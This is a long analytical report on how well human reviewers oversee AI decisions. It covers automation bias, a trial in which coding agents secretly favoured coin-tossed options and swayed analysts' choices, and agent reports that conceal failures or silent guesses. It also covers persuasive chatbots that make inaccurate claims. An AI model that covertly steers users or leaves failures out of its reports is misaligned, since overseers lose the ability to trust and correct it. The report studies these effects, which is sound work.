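One experiment with Swiss students can't show how reviewers perform in general. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the findings are directly relevant to human review. The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium.

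People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). For example, a bank's officers may make better decisions with software than without it, but the software might make even better decisions without the officers. A company that reports only the improvement over unaided staff leaves out the comparison with the software alone, which would show whether its reviewers add anything.

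The average also hides two opposite results. Combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

Two tasks from one experiment illustrate this. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. For people to improve on the AI, *h*/*f* had to exceed 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, on both tasks, because the AI was equally accurate on each. The override formula implies that people corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors about birds and spoiled at least 5% of its correct answers about hotel reviews.

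These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, so their results may not hold for language models. The same researchers now use AI agents to find new studies and update the analysis. The October 2026 version of *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

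Only 171 of the results support the second figure, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work. Still, the same pattern appeared in a set of studies that barely overlaps with the earlier one. Peer review takes time, so many of the studies must have tested models much weaker than today's. Newer models probably don't make human review more useful, since stronger models are more often better alone, and those are the cases where people made decisions worse in the earlier analysis.

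In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think this conclusion is too pessimistic. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical participant worked through about 30 cases in a single session without ever finding out when the AI had been wrong, which makes it hard to learn when to override it.

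When participants got both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, the human and AI together tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). The estimate for feedback with explanations rests on only 24 results and is compatible with no benefit. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them might explain the gap. It is plausible that feedback helps, but this may be of limited use to a bank, where an officer may wait years to find out whether a loan was a mistake.

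### When each knows something the other does not

If a machine already makes the best possible use of everything the reviewer can see, every override replaces a better guess with a worse one. The reviewer and the machine together can outperform either alone when each has information, or skill in using it, that the other lacks. This is called complementarity.

In this example, the software gets 900 of 1,000 loan files right. The officer accepts every recommendation except where a phone call has revealed something that was not in the file, such as a burst pipe that closed the bakery for a month. On those few files, the officer corrects 22 errors and wrongly overrides one correct recommendation, which raises accuracy from 90% to 92.1%. This officer catches only 22% of the software's errors, while the officer who made things worse caught 40%. Accuracy improves this time because *f* is only 1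 in 900, so *h*/*f* is 198.

An organisation should therefore try to keep the reviewer's information separate from the machine's. Experiments in *Beyond AI advice* compared two ways of combining human and AI judgement across ten datasets. In the usual arrangement, a person made a choice, saw the AI's advice and could then change it. In the alternative, a person and an AI judged each case independently, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. The alternative was more accurate.

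When the AI was right and the first person had disagreed, people who received its advice switched to the correct answer only 34% of the time, while independent tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. Because the AI was right on 77% of cases overall, the gains from confirming its correct answers outweighed the losses from endorsing its mistakes.

Another approach is to send people only the cases that the machine marks as uncertain. Suppose the bank's software is 99% accurate overall but only 60% accurate on the 2% of files that it marks this way. Those files contain four fifths of its errors. An officer who reviews only them needs *h*/*f* to exceed 1.5, whereas an officer who reviews everything needs it to exceed 99. This approach depends on the software correctly flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong, which the EDPS warns against taking for granted.

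Even when the right cases are sent to people, showing them the AI's answer can undo the benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had got right. On the questions it had got wrong, where people were most needed, the gain was 5.3 points and could easily have been chance. People adopted the AI's incorrect answers more often than not.

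Giving people and AI different parts of the work may be more promising. In the *AutoAnalysis* data, human-AI pairs compared more favorably with the better of the two working alone when the experiment divided the task between them. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, since those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Discrimination in hiring and lending

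Many people want a reviewer mainly to prevent discrimination, and accuracy is a poor measure of that. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested the effect of reviewers on discrimination for the European Commission, with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

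The researchers assigned the professionals to three groups of similar size. One group chose alone. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, these professionals followed the generic AI as much as others followed the fair one. Neither AI influenced the professionals strongly. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But a weak influence in one direction was enough to change which applicants succeeded. Professionals working alone had favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women.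 The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithms, and say that they did not observe automation bias. That seems right about how often people followed the advice, but it's odd to call it aversion when the AI still reversed the direction of the discrimination. The professionals overrode both systems often enough to lose money, and did so partly in favour of the kinds of applicant they already preferred.

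Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by following either AI completely, including the discriminatory one. So a professional who overrode the generic AI to treat women fairly might have made the decision less accurate. If the bank's override formula counts only performance, that professional looks like a bad reviewer. The bank has to decide what counts as a correct decision before it can tell whether its reviewers help.

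In later interviews and workshops, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that individual reviewers are not enough. It recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving the people who make them data on their own performance and possible biases.

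*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found a more encouraging result in real recruitment. It analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could consult or ignore the list, then search the database themselves. The study divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men, so 1 means equal treatment and a lower number means that recruiters contacted a smaller share of the women.

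If Jobindex had automatically contacted the AI's top recommendations, the ratio would have been 0.699. Recruiters who ignored the AI's list reached 0.813, and those who consulted it before searching reached 0.854. The improvement came from the candidates they found afterwards in their own searches, not from approving or rejecting the AI's suggestions. The ratio was 0.876 among the candidates they found themselves and 0.791 among those they took from the list, which is lower than for recruiters who never used the list. These recruiters could find people the AI had left out, whereas the Commission's participants could only choose between the two people on the screen.

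The comparison between 0.813 and 0.854 is less reliable than it looks, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed and its industry. The AI's top recommendations were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters consulted them (0.710), which suggests that these vacancies were different to begin with. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the candidates suited the jobs. A recruiter could raise it by contacting women with the wrong qualifications, and Jobindex does not know which candidates were hired.

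## How an AI recommendation changes the judgment of its reviewer

The shares of wrong and correct outputs that a reviewer overturns, *h* and *f* in the override formula, depend partly on what the reviewer sees first, although the formula treats them as properties of the reviewer. A loan officer who would have caught a mistake in a file with no recommendation may miss it after seeing the software's answer.

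### From the recommendation to the decision

Suppose the baker's file opens with "refuse, 20% chance of default". The officer sees that number before reading anything else, and it acts as an anchor, an effect that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Anchoring also happens between people, as when the opening price in a negotiation sets the range for later offers. The officer reads the accounts, thinks 20% is too high and settles on 16%. This feels to the officer like disagreeing with the software, but without the recommendation the officer would have estimated 10% from the same accounts.

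The reviewer then searches less widely for evidence. Once the winter accounts have confirmed the software's reason for refusing, the officer may read no further. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, quote an early description of automation bias by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, in which the machine's output becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". The same habit causes mistakes when the software raises no alarm, because an officer who expects it to flag forged invoices may stop looking for them.

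The officer then has to record a reason for the decision, and the recommendation comes with a well-written one. Borrowing it isn't necessarily wrong, because it may be a good reason. But the file then looks the same as one where the officer worked out the reason unaided, so an auditor can learn very little from it about whether the officer judged the case independently.

Fear of blame can affect even an officer who has judged the file independently. The bank notices when a loan defaults after an officer overrode a recommendation to refuse it, but never learns whether a bakery it refused would have repaid. An officer who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to follow a recommendation to refuse, even when fairly sure that it is wrong. This differs from automation bias because the officer still believes the recommendation is wrong. Teaching the officer to think harder won't help, since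 the officer has already reached the right answer.

Time pressure makes each of these effects worse, because agreeing is quicker than disagreeing. Suppose an officer needs 6 minutes to accept a recommendation but 24 to override one, because an override requires a second look and a memo. Each override then leaves the officer time for three fewer files.

### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

Anchoring and borrowed reasons both seem to have affected the people in the Anthropic trial that Herdagdelen and colleagues published in October 2026. The 50 participants were professional analysts who knew causal inference, the part of statistics used to work out what an intervention changed. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, and all had passed a test on the subject.

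Each analyst spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data about a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. A productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4% would justify extending it, but the board had not defined productivity. Turner sets out four choices the analysts had to make to reach a recommendation.

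| Choice | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how much farms changed after some of them joined ("difference-in-differences") | Compare the farms' levels directly and adjust for other differences |
| Which farms to assess | Farms that joined | The full membership |
| How to weight farms | Each farm equally | Larger producers more heavily |

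For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin toss decided which option the analyst's agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical choices, analysts picked the option that their agent favoured 86% of the time, an influence of 72 points. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that on 77% of these decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and that many analysts probably had no view yet. On 39% of them the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Much of the influence may therefore have come from agents giving a view to analysts who had none.

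That explanation works less well for analysts who had already taken a position. They switched 60% of the time when the agent's recommendation contradicted their position, and were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than when it agreed. However, this estimate probably rests on far fewer cases. The trial had 200 analytical decisions in all, and if the agent's recommendation came first in 77% of them, analysts took a position first in at most about 46.

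The lean's estimated direct effect on the final recommendation was weaker, at 17 points. A gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if the lean had no effect (p = 0.069), which misses the usual 5% threshold. The researchers also tested whether the lean made analysts recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, such as expanding a service they had found nearly useless. The estimated effect was 23 points, which is also too uncertain to rely on (p = 0.110).

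An agent that influenced the analysts' choices could also influence their recommendation, because each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. Suppose farms that take advice grow more wheat per hectare but also spend more on fertiliser, so that yield rises by 6% per hectare but only 2% per unit of cost. An agent that persuades the analyst to use the cost measure doesn't need to argue against a rollout, because an honest analyst will see that 2% is below the threshold and recommend discontinuing the service. In the trial, the leans on the four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the 72 points, but it is consistent with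 how the task worked.

The analysts' own accounts showed little of this influence. They remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None guessed that the agent had an assigned position. Analysts who followed the agent on every choice were as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

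The contrast between 77% and 15% doesn't prove that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. Someone persuaded by a good argument for difference-in-differences will naturally give that argument when asked for a reason, rather than say who suggested the method. Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, whom 新智元 quotes, called the result a classic case of subconscious manipulation, which seems too strong because the agent stated its view openly and gave true reasons. Herdagdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". It acted as an advocate, though the analysts thought of it as an assistant, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently.

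### How far the Anthropic trial can be trusted

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the data, and registering late weakens that protection. This hardly matters for the 72-point gap, which would appear under almost any reasonable analysis, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the borderline results.

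The agent also had instructions to take a side. An ordinary agent has no such instructions and might present both options, so its influence would presumably be smaller. But ordinary agents also tend to favor certain options. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned position made the same five choices in 91% of runs. The study used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts were new to agriculture, and people who knew farming might have insisted on the measure that farmers care about. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of professional experience in analysis.

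Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the AI's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could have detected only large differences between kinds of analyst.

Another comparison favours the AI. Eleven other analysts chose to work without it, and six of them (55%) produced analyses with serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of the analyses done with the agent. They also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. But the group was small, and analysts who chose to work alone may have differed in skill or care from those who accepted the agent's help. Still, the agent quite plausibly prevented mistakes. If so, it made the analyses more correct but less independent, and a bank or ministry that tracks only errors would not notice the loss of independence.

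The loss of independence is easier to see when many people use the same system. Suppose 100 teams study similar programmes and, without AI, would split evenly between two measures of productivity. If they all use an agent that favours yield per hectare, and it influences them as much as the agent influenced these analysts, 86 teams will choose yield per hectare. Yet 72 of the 100 teams would have chosen the other measure if the agent had favoured it, so someone who reads their reports could reasonably mistake the agent's influence for a consensus in the profession.

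### A heart-sound classifier that stopped working

Schlicker and colleagues tested deference on a task that, unlike the Greenfields analysts' task, had right answers. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests. The researchers had actually written its answers themselves, and made them right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the image of the heart sound on the screen also came from a different recording than the audio, which was another sign that something was wrong.

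Half the doctors saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened first, recorded their own answer, and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call the second arrangement cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they get help.

The doctors' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block the AI was 90% accurate, so the doctors' involvement lost some correct answers. Later they did better than the failing AI but worse than doctors working unaided, whose accuracy stayed roughly steady throughout. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so the doctors overrode 58% of its errors and accepted the other 42%.

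In the last block, doctors who recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. With 24 doctors in each group and wide variation between them, this gap could be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that judging first helped.

Anchoring alone does not easily explain this finding, because the doctors who judged first had formed a view before they saw the AI's answer. Their accuracy still dropped once they saw it, so some of them must have switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Fear of blame is not a good explanation either, because no patient depended on the answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors came to doubt themselves. As the AI got worse, the doctors' confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their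 trust in the AI did, even though those answers were no less accurate than before. They seem to have taken disagreement with a supposedly 96% accurate system as evidence that their own hearing was at fault.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about it had changed, 18 said that it had become less reliable.

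Real hospitals differ from this laboratory in ways that could raise or lower the number of errors caught. A doctor with a patient in the room can take a blood pressure reading or ask about breathlessness, and might catch more errors. But a real malfunction may be subtler than a system that gets everything wrong, and real doctors are tired and have other patients waiting. Everyone in the study also went through the blocks in the same order, and the last block combined two faults, so it isn't clear which fault produced its result.

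### The same grade with a different label

If the doctors deferred to the AI because of its reputation, believing that an answer came from an AI should change how people treat it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, that tested this with more than 1,300 teachers from Greece. Rigissa Megalokonomou and two co-authors showed the teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. Both groups saw the same grade, so anchoring on it cannot explain a difference between them.

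Teachers corrected overly generous grades at similar rates regardless of the label, but they were substantially less likely to correct overly harsh grades if they thought an AI had given them. The researchers estimate that this widened the "grading fairness gap" by 22%. Megalokonomou's explanation is that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence but don't see leniency that way.

Automation bias may therefore depend on what the machine recommends. If loan officers react as these teachers did, the baker could suffer, because a mistaken refusal is the harsh kind of error. A bank that tested its reviewers only on mistaken approvals would miss the problem.

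The teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or described themselves as confident with technology. These are roughly the people a school would put in charge of checking its AI. They may challenge AI grades less because they know more about what AI can do and have concluded that it is usually right.

### When deference is rational

If an AI is more accurate than its reviewer, a sensible reviewer should often follow it, and calling this a bias may be unfair.

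If a doctor judges 80% of heart sounds correctly, an AI judges 96% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, the AI alone is right in 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2% of cases and the doctor alone in 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%. With only two possible answers, they disagree when exactly one of them is right, so the AI is right in about six of every seven disagreements. A doctor who always accepts the AI's answer improves from 80% to 96%. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had been told to expect an AI of about this quality, so it was reasonable for them to take it seriously at first.

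Deference is also becoming reasonable on harder tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions, skills that researchers often call taste. It compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks, giving both the same budgets. A separate system wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. With 40 hours of computing time on one processor, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, exceeded the expert baseline at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. On tasks like these, a researcher who disagrees with such a model about which experiment to run next should probably try the model's suggestion.

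Those tasks are easy to verify, though, and somebody else had already chosen the problem, so success on them is weaker evidence about tasks that have no clear score. A researcher can tell when the model's experiment fails. The Greenfields analysts would never have found out whether yield per hectare was the better measure, because the answer depended on what the cooperative cared about.

In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six leading models read recent research papers, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them. A separate system then attempted all 415 proposals, and AI auditors judged the results. The models' top choices matched the auditors' most valued experiment more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they did better than choosing whichever experiment the model had written down first. The models produced many worthwhile ideas, but there was much less reason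 to trust their judgment of which idea was best, which is the judgment a busy researcher would most want to rely on.

The argument from superior judgment fails for a different reason in the Anthropic trial. A coin toss determined whether an analyst's agent favoured yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost on the same data, so following the agent could not have made the analysts right more often. They had no way of knowing this, and trusting a capable system that had been useful throughout the hour may have been sensible. The trial shows how much the analysts depended on the agent, but not that they were foolish to do so.

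### Being right and being a check

A patient who asks for a second opinion wants another doctor to examine them. If the second doctor instead reads the first doctor's notes and agrees because the first doctor is excellent, the second doctor is probably right but hasn't given the patient a second opinion.

A reviewer who always defers to an AI has the same weakness. Decisions are as accurate as the AI, which may be very accurate, but the reviewer adds nothing and cannot tell when the AI has stopped working. In the heart-sound example, a doctor who is right 80% of the time should disagree with an AI that is right 96% of the time on about 22% of recordings. If the AI breaks and is always wrong, the doctor will disagree with it whenever the doctor is right, which is 80% of the time. The doctor can't be sure who is right about any single recording, and may be wise to defer on most of them, but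 a rise in disagreements from 22% to 80% is strong evidence that the AI has a fault.

Disagreements with the AI can show a doctor that it is getting worse only if the doctor judges cases independently and keeps count. A doctor who adopts the AI's answer before thinking will see no disagreements, however badly the AI is doing. The doctors in the experiment who judged first had recorded their own answers, so they had this evidence, but only a third noticed the decline, even when the researchers asked about it. They treated each disagreement as a separate question about a heart, and nobody had asked them to add the disagreements up.

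So a reviewer can consistently be advised to follow the AI often and to keep an independent view. Accuracy is therefore the wrong test of whether oversight is working. If a hospital's doctors have learned to agree with an excellent AI, its results will be excellent until the AI fails. Until then, its records will look the same as those of a hospital whose doctors would have caught the failure.

### Losing the skill to disagree

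Relying on a machine can also erode a reviewer's ability to form an independent view. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues explain it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skill and awareness of the situation, which leaves them least prepared when they need to step in. The system handles the routine cases that people would have practised on and leaves them the cases it fails at.

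Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies at several centres. After the doctors had become used to an AI that highlights suspicious growths, they found fewer growths when they worked without it. Because the study was observational, with no random assignment of doctors to use AI, other changes over the same period, such as in the patients or the workload, could explain part of the decline.

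Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 52 software developers who were still learning. AI assistance lowered scores on a later comprehension test, except among developers who asked the AI to explain things instead of delegating the work to it. The developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Still, the overall result suggests that AI assistance can keep people from learning a skill, which is a different problem from letting an existing skill decline. A new loan officer who starts with the software may never learn to read accounts, whereas an experienced officer may get worse at it.

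Losing a skill is a problem for reviewers because their job is to know when an answer is wrong. It matters less for people who only need the answer, which is why few of us miss long division. An organisation could accept the loss in its reviewers if it also stopped claiming that they were a safeguard.

It isn't clear how much expertise protects people. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals complete a data-science hiring test with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the output, and finished less as a result. But the sample was small, experience made no difference to the results for heart sounds, and expertise did not reliably protect the Greenfields analysts. Perhaps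 expertise helps people notice broken work, but helps less when the work is sound and only the choice behind it is open to question.

If expertise does help reviewers, the supply of experts matters. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions, while managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment. Hiring people who already have judgment depends on someone else training them.

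### Approval fatigue and the agent's own report

The loan officer sees one recommendation per file, while someone using an AI coding agent may have to approve dozens of actions in an afternoon. Most are harmless, so the user learns that the right response is nearly always "yes". Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when users then stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts.

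Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without asking for approval more often than newer users do, but also interrupt it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Newer users interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages) and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble.

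That is plausible, and it may be better than clicking "yes" forty times, but the figures don't establish it. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, and they may have worked differently from the start. The figures also don't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% came when the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

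Anthropic also tries to reduce approval fatigue by letting users approve a whole plan before the work begins. Reviewing one plan carefully is probably better than approving forty steps inattentively. But the agent writes the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

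When an agent finishes a task, the user often relies on the agent's own account of its work, and may have little alternative. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. People read summaries instead, which can leave things out. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures.

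An omission of this kind is harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong recommendation. Suppose the salon owner's agent cannot find the file of opening hours, fills in nine to five, and reports that the booking page is finished without mentioning the guess. Every sentence in the report may be true, but the owner has no recommendation to disagree with and no reason to look further. The owner will discover the problem when a customer arrives and finds the salon closed.

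Agents also stop to consult people, which is a useful safeguard. On complex tasks, Claude Code did so more often than its users interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35% of these stops, was to present a choice between approaches. The user then makes the decision, just as the Greenfields analysts were free to choose either option at every step. But the agent has chosen when to ask and which options to offer, and it has usually described them as well.

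## How conversation with AI changes beliefs and choices

The loan officer comes to the baker's file with beliefs formed long before the software recommended anything, such as a view on whether small shops have a future. People increasingly discuss such questions with chatbots, so an AI system can influence a decision without seeing the file. Much of the evidence on how strong this influence is comes from experiments about politics, though others have covered money, health and personal conflicts.

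### How experiments measure influence

In a typical experiment, researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100, then have them talk to an AI and ask again. Suppose 1,000 people rate their agreement with closing their town's high street to cars. Half, chosen at random, talk to an AI that argues for the closure, and the other half, the control group, talk to an AI about cooking. Average agreement rises from 45 to 58 in the first group and from 45 to 47 in the control group. The estimated effect of the arguments is 11 points, the first group's 13-point rise minus the 2 points that the control group suggests people would have moved anyway, perhaps because the survey made them think about traffic.

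The result depends on what the control group does. If its members read arguments for closing the street instead of chatting about cooking, the comparison estimates only what conversation adds to reading.

The 11-point effect is a change in the average answer, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. A rise of 11 points would change the vote of someone who started at 45, but not of someone who started at 80. The effect also isn't comparable with the 72-point influence of the lean in the Greenfields trial, which counted choices and compared two opposite leans. If an AI that argued against closing the street lowered agreement by 11 points, switching between the two leans would move the average answer by 22 points.

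A follow-up weeks or months later shows whether the change lasts, though only among people who agree to come back. Choices with real stakes show whether people act on what they say, but the stakes are usually a pound or two. How people decide whether to donate a bonus is therefore weak evidence of how they would decide whether to remortgage a house.

None of these measures can separate persuasion from manipulation, because a sound argument and a trick can move an answer by the same amount. Researchers also need evidence about how the change happened. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes looking at whether the system has an incentive to change people, intends to change them, does so covertly, and harms them. Researchers can test for covertness by giving an assistant a hidden incentive and asking users afterwards whether they noticed. Intent is harder to test because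 it is unclear whether a language model has intentions at all.

### What makes a chatbot politically persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports experiments with nearly 77,000 UK adults. Each participant discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them to take a particular side. On average, these conversations moved people 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

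The researchers then tested what makes a model more persuasive. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. The later training that developers use to shape how a model behaves could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also used past conversations to train a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of the much larger GPT-4o. A campaign with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, and the safeguards of the large AI companies would not stop it.

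Giving the model information about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, much less than many people had feared. A 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues found a more worrying result. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did not reliably beat people. The two studies used different tasks and ways of personalising, and the estimate from the first, much larger study seems the safer guide to political conversations with strangers.

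Models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. They moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques from psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to persuade. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

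This reduced accuracy. The researchers used an AI system, which they had tested against professional fact-checkers, to rate more than 466,000 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

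The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model producing 25 facts in ten minutes runs out of good ones. Even if the falsehoods are only a by-product of this, listeners would still go away believing them.

AI systems also persuaded voters when Hause Lin and colleagues had them argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, in experiments published in *Nature* in 2025. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as showing that the systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. In the American experiment, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. This is smaller than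 most of the effects on policy issues, as one would expect when people have already chosen a side.

### AI against champion debaters

A 9-point effect is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a control conversation did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

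The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved only slightly, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

The AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI gave people far more reasons than the debaters did in the same quarter of an hour, and few people can check 37 claims in that time. This explains its lead without assuming that it had a special insight into human weakness.

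Whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect). This is discouraging for human review, which relies on people noticing when something is wrong.

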